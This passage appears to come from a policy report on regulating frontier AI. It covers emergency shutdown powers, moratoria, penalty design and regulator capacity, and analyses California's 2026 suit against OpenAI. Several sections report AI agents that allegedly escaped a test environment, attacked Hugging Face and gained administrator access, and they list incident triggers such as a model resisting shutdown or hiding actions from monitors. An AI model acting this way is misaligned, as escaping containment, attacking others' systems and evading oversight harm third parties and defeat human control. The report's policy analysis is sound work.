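Alder would spend more than six weeks without its model before it could bring an ordinary challenge in court. Alder releases a new version every six weeks, so a mistaken order could last longer than a version's commercial life. The hearing offers limited protection because the Secretary can choose the hearing officer. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. However, the bill bars a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

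The trigger could also be too demanding, because a risk counts as catastrophic only above the bill's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Secretary would have had to show that OpenAI's agents could plausibly do something far worse than they had just done. The bill sets no minimum probability, so much would depend on how willing the Secretary was to infer from a smaller incident that a catastrophic one was possible.

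Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask the court to block any other attempt. This would discourage another improvised shutdown but might not prevent one, because officials could give a different reason, such as keeping American technology away from foreign rivals.

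### The Homeland Security bill and Article 93

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a competing bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after determining that an incident had occurred. Qualifying incidents include:

- a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down;
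- a model hiding its actions from a monitor;
- a loss of control;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

The Department of Homeland Security could therefore act after a model had deceived its monitors, even if no catastrophe was near. It could not act on a laboratory test showing that a model could help design a dangerous virus, because no incident would have happened, but the Secretary of Commerce could do so under the FRONTIER Act.

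The shutdown bill would also require companies to maintain the technical ability to cut off users, stop the model from running and shut it down. This is valuable because an order achieves nothing if the company can't carry it out. Companies would also have to preserve the weights and activity data, so that a shutdown would not destroy the evidence.

However, the bill would exclude incidents during "structured testing". Its main example is red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a controlled environment. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and then left the controlled environment, so OpenAI and the government could each cite the text in a dispute over whether the exclusion applies. The bill also covers a company only if it makes the technology available to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it, so a model used only by its developer's own staff may not be covered.

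The two bills would conflict if Congress passed both unchanged. The FRONTIER Act makes its own procedure the only one for imminent catastrophic risks unless another law expressly refers to it, and the shutdown bill does not.

The EU's equivalent power is already in force. Article 93, in the text published by the European Commission, lets the Commission "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, whereas a withdrawal only has to be necessary and appropriate. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request.

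The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. As Christoph explains, if the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This process is better suited to a fault that the company can fix over several months than to an emergency, such as an AI agent attacking a hospital. Draft rules from spring 2026 included a power to order interim measures, which the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit, strongly supported.

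| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill | Bill | In force |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred | Breach of duties or serious systemic risk |
| Time limit | 45 days, then 90, renewable | None stated | None stated |
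| First review by officials | Decision within 40 days | Reconsideration within about 7 days; silence counts as refusal | Normally a chance to respond before the measure |
| Access to a court | Only after a final order | Immediately, for up to 60 days after the order | EU courts |

The FRONTIER Act has the best rules for ending an order, while the shutdown bill lets a company get to court faster. Congress could combine these strengths by keeping the 45-day limit and letting a judge hear an urgent challenge to a provisional order within about a week.

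### Suspensions of ChatGPT, Grok and Cruise

Governments have already suspended AI products under laws written for other purposes. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that the company had not told people how it used their data, had no adequate legal basis for training on it, and did not check whether users were children. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

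On 11 April the authority published its terms for ChatGPT's return. By the end of the month OpenAI had to explain how it used data, state a valid legal basis for that use, let people object to it, and ask users their age. It had until 30 September to introduce an age-verification system. ChatGPT came back on 28 April. The suspension lasted four weeks instead of six months because the authority let OpenAI bring the service back before age verification was in place.

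Some users also got around the halt, since a national block on an online service mostly stops people who won't take the trouble to evade it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that the output of Italian software developers on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for evading internet blocks rose.

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after users generated sexualised images of real women and of children. Indonesia acted first, on 10 January. All three countries restored access within about three weeks, after the company promised stronger safeguards, and Indonesia warned that it could block Grok again. It is hard to tell how much the blocks achieved on their own, because the company was already restricting its image tools and British regulators had opened an investigation.

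The suspension of Cruise had much larger consequences. On 2 October 2023, another driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says Cruise showed its officials a video that ended at the first stop. The officials learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

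Cruise said it had shown officials the whole video. Lawyers it later hired found that staff had tried to play the full version in meetings with regulators, but connection problems had interfered and staff had not mentioned the dragging. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The department set no end date, but told Cruise what it needed to do to apply for reinstatement. Cruise could still test cars with a human driver on board.

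The fines that followed totaled only about $2.1 million: Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal car-safety regulator and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report. Its parent company, General Motors, had put more than $10 billion into the business and stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Competition and development costs contributed to that decision, but the lost permit clearly hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. California could act within weeks because Cruise needed a permit to operate, whereas frontier developers need no permit to release a model there.

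### Grounding the 737 MAX and limiting its production

Regulators can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether to stop a product. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, China grounded the model the next day. Britain, the EU and Australia followed on 12 March. That evening the head of the FAA, the American regulator, said its review had found no systemic performance problem and no basis for grounding. The FAA grounded the model on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage pointed to similarities with the first crash.

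The other regulators considered two crashes of a new model within five months enough reason to ground it, while the FAA waited for evidence of a common cause. The other regulators had the better rule for suspensions, because grounding a plane for a few days by mistake costs money, but leaving a faulty one in service can kill everyone aboard.

The FAA's more serious mistake came after the first crash, in October 2018. It reminded pilots how to respond to the fault but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. An AI regulator that receives a similar forecast should have to explain in writing why it is not ordering a halt.

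The FAA kept the plane grounded for 20 months. It required new flight-control software, changes to the wiring, pilot training and a test flight of each stored aircraft. European officials carried out their own review and waited another two months before letting the plane fly. Because several regulators could decide separately, some grounded the plane while the FAA hesitated, and some kept it grounded after the FAA approved its return.

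A regulator can also limit an activity without stopping it. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 similar planes for inspection. It then capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month until it was satisfied with the company's quality control. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The cap was easy to check, and Boeing could keep earning money while it fixed its factories. An AI regulator might similarly freeze the number of agents a developer may run at once until the developer shows that it can monitor them.

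### How three moratoria ended

In July 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The experiments would have given bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or DNA from animal viruses. No law required scientists to comply, but they generally appear to have done so.

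The halt ended seven months later at a conference in Asilomar, California, where about 140 participants agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Few laboratories could do these experiments, and several of the people requesting the halt would have to stop their own work. The scientists also had little money at stake because the biotechnology industry barely existed, whereas AI companies would give up far more in a halt.

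The US government enforced its next well-known halt to biological research by withholding funding. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, it paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, 10 of which the National Institutes of Health later exempted. It ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing such experiments before funding them.

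The government could enforce the pause by withholding money, but it could not do this to privately funded or foreign laboratories. Its scope was also disputed, because it depended on what scientists could reasonably expect an experiment to do. In 2016 officials decided that the pause did not cover an American-funded project on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, and people still argue about that decision.

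The 2010 halt on deep-water drilling was legally binding from the start, but a court still blocked it. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the Interior Department suspended drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells. Companies that supplied the rigs sued, and on 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the suspension. He found that the government had not explained why one rig's failure made all the others an immediate danger. A government report had also wrongly implied that outside engineers supported the halt.

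On 12 July the department issued a new suspension with fuller reasons, and defined it by type of drilling equipment instead of water depth. It lifted this suspension in October, several weeks early, after adopting new safety rules. But companies then had to meet those rules, and the department did not approve the first new well of the kind it had halted until the end of February 2011.

A halt is easier to sustain if people can tell which work has to stop. Berg's letter named particular experiments, and Boeing had a monthly production limit. The drilling halt used an equally clear measure, but failed in court because the government had not connected that measure to the danger. It also helped that each case involved few participants, since the authorities or other scientists could notice if someone carried on. A stated exit condition gave the people affected a reason to work towards safer rules.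 The virus pause had one, but officials took three years to meet it.

### The case for and against an AI moratorium

In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer stopped. The request had a fairly clear scope and a time limit, but unlike Berg's letter, it came mostly from people who did not control the work they wanted to halt.

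On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to create tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more of the work of building better AI systems. Creating such tools is a smaller step than imposing a moratorium, which would require them.

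The main argument for a moratorium is that orders against individual models may come too late. Officials can suspend a model only after someone identifies it as dangerous, and OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim. If AI systems begin to improve their successors quickly, the dangerous period could be over before officials finish a 30-day hearing. Even if every company would prefer to slow down, each also has a reason to keep going, because it may lose customers and staff to the others if it stops alone. A moratorium that binds all of them would remove that reason.

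Opponents argue first that a halt would deprive people of benefits, for example by delaying medical discoveries. A halt could also interfere with safety research, since some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models. If developers kept buying chips during the pause, they might train a much larger model as soon as it ended, making a bigger jump than they would have made through steady progress. Legislators could reduce these problems by allowing safety tests to continue and by limiting the computing power developers may use after the pause. Both measures require inspectors who can tell safety research from ordinary development, which is difficult because the two often use the same methods.

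Rival countries are the hardest problem for a general pause. If only the United States stopped, Chinese developers could catch up or move ahead, and American officials would lose influence over how companies build the most powerful systems. Even Amodei, who proposed the waiting period for new models, opposes a general pause. Supporters answer that a lead is worth little if nobody can control the technology. Both arguments can be right, and the weight each deserves depends on the size of the lead, the probability of losing control, and whether other countries would join.

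The Cold War halt in nuclear testing is a partial precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The halt lasted almost three years, partly because each side could detect most large explosions from abroad. It ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

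Training a frontier model is easier to hide than a nuclear explosion, but it takes large data centres and specialised chips from a few suppliers. Inspectors could monitor both. Detecting forbidden research inside a data centre that also serves ordinary customers would be much harder, and more efficient training would steadily weaken any limit based on computing power.

The record therefore supports a narrow, conditional halt more than a general one. For example, governments could bar developers from letting AI agents design and train new frontier models without human approval of each training run. The rule would take effect once the United States, China and any other country with a frontier developer accepted inspections, and would lapse after six months unless those countries renewed it. It would end earlier if independent teams failed to get agents past the developers' containment in an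 agreed number of attempts. Neither Article 93 nor the two House bills would authorise such a rule, because they allow measures only against particular companies or models. An American moratorium would need a new act of Congress, and a worldwide one would need an agreement that no government has yet proposed in detail.

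## Setting penalties that change behaviour

A company is more likely to obey a suspension order, or meet any other duty in an AI law, if disobeying would cost it more than complying. Economists have a simple test for whether a fine is large enough, and the largest fines that California and New York can impose under their new AI laws fail it by a wide margin.

### The deterrence calculation

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating offenders as people who weigh what they gain by breaking a rule against the punishment they expect. On this view, a fine deters only if:

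fine × probability of punishment > gain from the violation

Suppose an AI company with $50 billion in yearly revenue skips tests it promised in its safety framework, which lets it release a model a month early and gain $300 million. The company thinks there is a 25% chance that the authorities will discover the breach and punish it. To outweigh the gain, the fine must exceed $300 million divided by 0.25, which is $1.2 billion. If the fine were $1 billion, the company's expected loss would be $250 million, so it would still expect to gain $50 million from the breach.

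The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $1.5 billion for Elm. That passes the test only if the European Commission is willing to impose nearly the full amount and the chance of punishment stays above 20%. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of Elm's revenue. California would have to prove more than 1,200 separate violations to have the same effect.

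A government can also make punishment more likely. If better reporting and inspection doubled Elm's chance of being punished to 50%, a fine of just over $600 million would be enough to deter it.

### What the formula leaves out

Damage to a company's reputation can cost it more than the fine, depending on whom the company harmed. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts, and found that reputational damage cost them more than seven times as much as all their legal penalties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found no such effect for companies that broke environmental laws, whose market value fell by roughly the amount of their legal penalties. Investors and customers punish a company that cheats them, but pollution mostly harms people who do no business with the polluter. The attack on Hugging Face was closer to pollution,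 since OpenAI's customers lost nothing and had little reason to leave.

Delay makes a fine cheaper. If Elm can earn 10% a year on its money, a $1.2 billion fine that it pays in five years costs it about $745 million in today's money. To have the same effect as $1.2 billion paid today, a fine paid in five years without interest would have to be about $1.9 billion, which is more than the EU maximum.

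Legal costs can strengthen or weaken deterrence. Elm has to pay its lawyers even if it wins, which adds to the expected cost of a violation. But a regulator with a small legal staff may accept a low settlement to avoid years of litigation, and a company that knows this will expect a smaller fine.

The formula fails for a company that could not pay for the harm it causes. A start-up worth $2 billion might run a 1% risk of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm would be $5 billion, but the start-up can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss would be $20 million, however large the fine. The economist Steven Shavell, who analysed this problem in the 1980s, saw it as a reason for governments to set safety rules in advance.

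### Maximum penalties in the AI laws and bills

The last column of the table shows each maximum applied to a single 30-day breach by Elm, assuming that California and New York would count a continuing breach once.

| Instrument | Status | Maximum penalty | One 30-day breach by Elm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion |
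| SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million |
| FRONTIER Act, most duties | Bill | $1 million per violation per day | $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | Bill | $10 million per violation per day; wilful violations are crimes | $300 million |
| Schatz-Warner bill | Bill | $250,000 per violation per day | $7.5 million |

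Legislators in both states first proposed higher penalties. SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million during its passage, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York's first version allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster, before the amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The original amounts would not have deterred Elm either, since it earns $10 million in under two hours.

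Under § 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code (2025), the penalty must also depend on how severe the violation is, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's new office can impose one small penalty itself, $1,000 a day after a hearing, on a developer that fails to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information.

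Small fines can make violations more common. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late. Late collections at those six roughly doubled, apparently because parents came to see the fine as a price for extra childcare. This is weak evidence about AI developers, since companies may respond to fines differently from parents. But a developer could easily treat a $1 million fine as the price of an early release.

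Daily penalties suit violations that continue, such as hiding an incident. But under the FRONTIER Act, a single breach would have to last more than 1,200 days before the maximum penalty exceeded $1.2 billion. Under the Schatz-Warner bill (the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act), it would have to last more than 13 years. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the bill on 24 September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

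The penalty for defying an emergency order looks much tougher at $10 million a day, and officials would usually notice if a public model stayed online. But Elm takes in about $137 million a day. If half of that came from the suspended model, Elm could pay the penalty and keep most of the model's revenue. Its executives would probably worry more about prosecution than the fine. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes wilful violations of these orders as criminal.

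### Evidence on inspections, publicity and fines

Some of the best evidence on enforcement comes from workplace safety, where fines are usually small. California's workplace-safety agency randomly chose some businesses in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar, eligible businesses that the agency had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected businesses relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

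The likely explanation is that inspectors find hazards and managers then fix them. An AI inspector could similarly prompt managers to fix a badly isolated test environment, but only if the inspector recognised the weakness.

Publicity can have a larger effect because it reaches companies that nobody has inspected. In 2009 the federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a threshold of roughly $40,000. Johnson (2020) compared the areas around workplaces with penalties just above the threshold to those around workplaces just below it. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. OSHA would have needed about 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

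Publicity about frontier developers would probably add less, since journalists already follow them closely and there are few other developers to warn. It could still expose violations that now stay in confidential files. Requiring the regulator to publish every penalty, with the facts behind it, would cost very little.

Fines seem to deter violations more than warnings alone. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two thirds. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. The mills appear to have treated the fine as a sign that the regulator was serious, so the size of an AI regulator's first penalty may matter less than the signal it sends to other developers.

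### Data-protection fines that companies have not paid

Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Ireland's regulator supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there. By the start of 2026 it had imposed about €4 billion in fines but collected only about €20 million, or 0.5%. Under Irish law, the regulator cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it, and the largest fines were under appeal.

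The biggest fine under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was the €1.2 billion imposed on Meta in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. It equalled about four days of Meta's revenue. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021. Amazon appealed, and the first court did not rule until March 2025. Amazon then appealed again.

Some companies refuse to pay. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial-recognition database from photographs on the internet. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million. Clearview argues that European law does not apply to it, and because it has no European office, regulators have nothing to seize.

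The AI Act should avoid part of this problem. The Commission itself fines developers of general-purpose models, and companies that appeal against its fines normally have to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. An American or Asian developer without European assets could still refuse to pay, but would then struggle to keep selling in Europe.

### Limits on growth, consent orders and deleted models

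A regulator can restrict a company's business until the company fixes a problem, which avoids having to estimate how much the company gained from it. To meet sales targets, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its management and controls.

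The original order called for an outside review of the improvements by September 2018, but the Federal Reserve did not lift the cap until June 2025. In the meantime, the assets of JPMorgan Chase, a rival, grew by about 70%. Wells Fargo also paid billions of dollars in fines over the accounts and other misconduct, but a fine ends when the bank pays it. Under the cap, the bank lost business every day, which gave its directors a continuing reason to finish the improvements.

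An AI regulator could cap a developer's computing power or its number of business customers in the same way. The cap would need exit conditions that an outsider can check, because one that lasts seven years would probably put an AI company out of business. The regulator would also need clear legal authority, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides.

A consent order is a binding settlement in which a company accepts specified duties, often with outside monitoring. These orders matter in the United States because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice but can seek penalties once the company breaks an order.

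Facebook accepted an order on privacy in 2012. In 2019 the FTC concluded that Facebook had broken it, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year. Its share price rose when the press first reported the amount, which suggests investors had expected worse. The new settlement also required its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify every quarter that the privacy programme complied.

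Monitoring under the first order had been weak. The accounting firm PwC reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, when Facebook already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of users. A consent order for an AI developer should therefore let the regulator choose the monitor and read the unedited reports.

The FTC has also made companies delete models built with unlawfully obtained data. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models trained on its users' photographs. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers paid $1.5 million to settle an FTC case about children's data, and had to delete any algorithms derived from that data.

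Deleting a model directly removes what the company gained from the violation, so the regulator does not have to estimate its value. But training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so deletion would be disproportionate if the unlawful data were only a few thousand files in a much larger training set. Deletion is also poorly suited to penalising an unsafe test, where the fault lies in how the company ran the model, and it does not remove copies of the weights that other people have downloaded.

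### What Boeing and Volkswagen paid

A settlement that sets the penalty equal to a company's gain deters only a company that is certain to be caught. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal case over its deception of the FAA about the 737 MAX. Most of this was compensation, with $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of the 346 people who died. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, which prosecutors based on what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots.

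In exchange, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance. Two days before the three years ended, the panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines plane. In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December, partly because it gave the court too small a role in choosing and overseeing an outside monitor.

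In 2025 the government instead offered Boeing an agreement without a conviction. Boeing had to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for its own safety and compliance programmes. It could choose its own compliance consultant, and no independent monitor would report to the court. The judge criticised the agreement but dismissed the case in November 2025.

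The grounding itself cost Boeing far more, over $20 billion in compensation, production delays and other expenses. That loss gives other manufacturers a strong reason to avoid a similar disaster, but it does little to discourage a deception that a company expects never to cause a crash.

Volkswagen paid much more for cheating on emissions tests, although the cheating caused no single visible fatal accident. Its main American settlement in 2016 was worth up to $14.7 billion, including about $10 billion to buy back cars and compensate owners. In 2017 it agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. By 2020 the scandal had cost the company more than €30 billion worldwide.

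The difference comes largely from how the law counted violations. American law allowed a penalty of up to $37,500 for each car, and Volkswagen had sold nearly 600,000 of the affected cars in the United States, so the theoretical maximum was about $22 billion. Regulators could therefore threaten a penalty that even a huge company could not ignore. An AI law could similarly set a penalty for each affected user or each computer system that an agent enters.

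Even this threat had not stopped Volkswagen from cheating, because the company had good reason to think its test-detecting software would keep it from being caught.

### Holding executives personally liable

The people who decide to take a risk may collect a bonus for an early release and leave before the company pays a fine. Personal liability makes them bear part of the consequences. It is also useful when a catastrophe would cause more damage than the company could pay for, because its executives still have careers and liberty to lose.

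In 2020 a banking regulator fined Wells Fargo's former chief executive, John Stumpf, $17.5 million and banned him from the industry. American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison, and in May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers, almost ten years after the company admitted cheating on emissions tests. No senior Boeing executive faced charges over the 737 MAX.

Prosecutors often struggle to prove what a senior manager knew. Britain reduced this problem in banking by requiring firms to name the manager responsible for each important area. In 2018, a failed computer migration locked TSB customers out of their accounts. A regulator later fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to manage a supplier, and did not have to show that he had intended any harm.

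The penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall on the company. A legislature could also require a named executive to certify each year that the developer has followed its safety framework, with personal penalties for knowingly or carelessly false statements. Penalising only knowingly false statements would encourage executives to avoid hearing bad news, while very strict liability might lead capable people to refuse the safety job.

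Florida is already trying to hold an AI executive liable under older laws. Its Attorney General filed a suit in June 2026 alleging that ChatGPT has harmed the state's residents and seeking to make OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pay personally for what the suit calls reckless and wilful conduct. The University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026) counts the case among the most significant that a state attorney has brought against an AI company.

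### California's suit against OpenAI

California, too, relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title of the Attorney General's complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. In February, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which the company denied in Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026).

SB 53 would have been a weak basis for the case. California's emergency office had already said that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold. The state might still have argued that OpenAI broke its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring the framework calls for. But SB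 53's penalty section caps penalties at $1 million per violation and does not provide for an order to change the company's practices.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state does not have to prove that anyone lost money, and a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. California alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured its customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

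A public nuisance is an activity that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. A public nuisance claim lets the state act against a continuing danger without waiting for a disaster or showing that OpenAI broke an AI-specific rule. The complaint describes attacks on several outside targets and on OpenAI itself, where agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

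California asks for four things:

- an injunction, which is a court order to stop or change the unlawful conduct;
- abatement, meaning that OpenAI must remove the alleged nuisance;
- disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up money it gained unlawfully;
- civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation, from both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes the suit as seeking damages, but civil penalties punish a company rather than compensate its victims.

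The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Headwaters Wire reports the state's allegation that about 700 agents took roughly 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face. If each action were a violation, the maximum would be $44 million for each defendant. A count based on how many Californians received misleading assurances could be far higher. In a case against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, a California court counted each misleading brochure and similar communication as a violation. An appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million in 2022, at $1,250 per violation.

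The injunction may matter more than the money, because a company would need the court's permission to abandon the safeguards it required, but can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. Headwaters Wire also reports that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October.

The nuisance claim is harder to predict. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. They settled for $305 million in 2019, 19 years after the case began. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, refusing to extend nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. California's case against OpenAI partly avoids that objection because it concerns the company's own tests, not what customers did with a product.

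OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out, and says it wants to work with the Attorney General on "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". Some evidence supports its claim that other laboratories have the same problem. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. In the same month as California's suit, a group of nonprofits led by the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued OpenAI and four other developers (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). However, an industry-wide problem supports an industry-wide rule more than it rebuts the allegation that OpenAI misled people.

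The FRONTIER Act would limit state AI rules, but it would probably still allow this kind of suit. The summary from Representative Trahan's office lists generally applicable laws among those the Act preserves.

### When a fine needs a jury

California has to prove its case in court before it can collect a penalty. Congress might prefer to let a federal agency impose fines itself, which is usually faster, but the Supreme Court has restricted this. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own judges to impose penalties for securities fraud, because the claim resembled traditional fraud and the penalties were meant to punish.

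On 4 June 2026 the Court limited that ruling. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered four mobile phone companies to pay a total of nearly $200 million for failing to protect customers' location data. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one because the FCC's orders do not bind the companies. A company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department must then sue within five years and prove the whole case again to a jury. Until the department wins, the unpaid sum earns no interest and the FCC cannot hold it against the company.

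Lower courts have disagreed about how far *Jarkesy* reaches. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy’s Limit* describes rulings that blocked penalties over tobacco products and overturned an FTC order against a tax company's advertising. It also reports that many other courts have resisted such challenges. Its author works for an organisation that supported the FCC's side before the Supreme Court. The Court has also agreed to hear *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards*, a case about penalties against an employer of foreign farm workers. Its ruling could clarify when an agency may decide a case without a jury.

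This objection mostly does not apply to the AI laws. The Seventh Amendment does not bind state agencies, and the larger penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a lawsuit. The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could enforce the FRONTIER Act's $1 million daily penalties. If the Schatz-Warner bill let its new board impose fines directly, a developer could challenge them under *Jarkesy*, particularly for offences that resemble fraud, such as lying about test results.

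Congress could copy the FCC's procedure and let an AI agency publish its findings and propose a fine, with a jury trial for any company that refuses to pay. The findings would be public even while the fine remained unpaid. However, the Justice Department could decline to sue, so an administration that favoured a developer could leave the fine uncollected. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can avoid this dependence on the Justice Department by giving an agency authority to bring its own cases in court.

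## Building a regulator that is able and willing to act

Officials often have a power and do not use it, as when a fine goes uncollected. The American car-safety agency twice decided not to investigate airbag failures in General Motors cars, and the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash. Two well-documented cases, one in nuclear power and one in banking, show how this hesitation develops inside an agency.

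### The shutdown order for Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of certain reactors to check the tubes in their reactor lids for cracks by 31 December, or explain why they could safely wait. The check required a shutdown. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled at the end of March 2002.

The NRC had good reason to suspect a leak at Davis-Besse. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office. In September NRC staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of five safety principles. In November they drafted a shutdown order, *Order Modifying License*, which would have taken effect immediately.

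The NRC then asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day the company offered to lower the reactor's temperature by seven degrees Fahrenheit, assign an operator to start emergency cooling, and shut down by 16 February. The NRC accepted within days, although one of its officials regarded the measures as "window dressing". After the shutdown, workers discovered that acid had eaten through the lid to a thin lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure.

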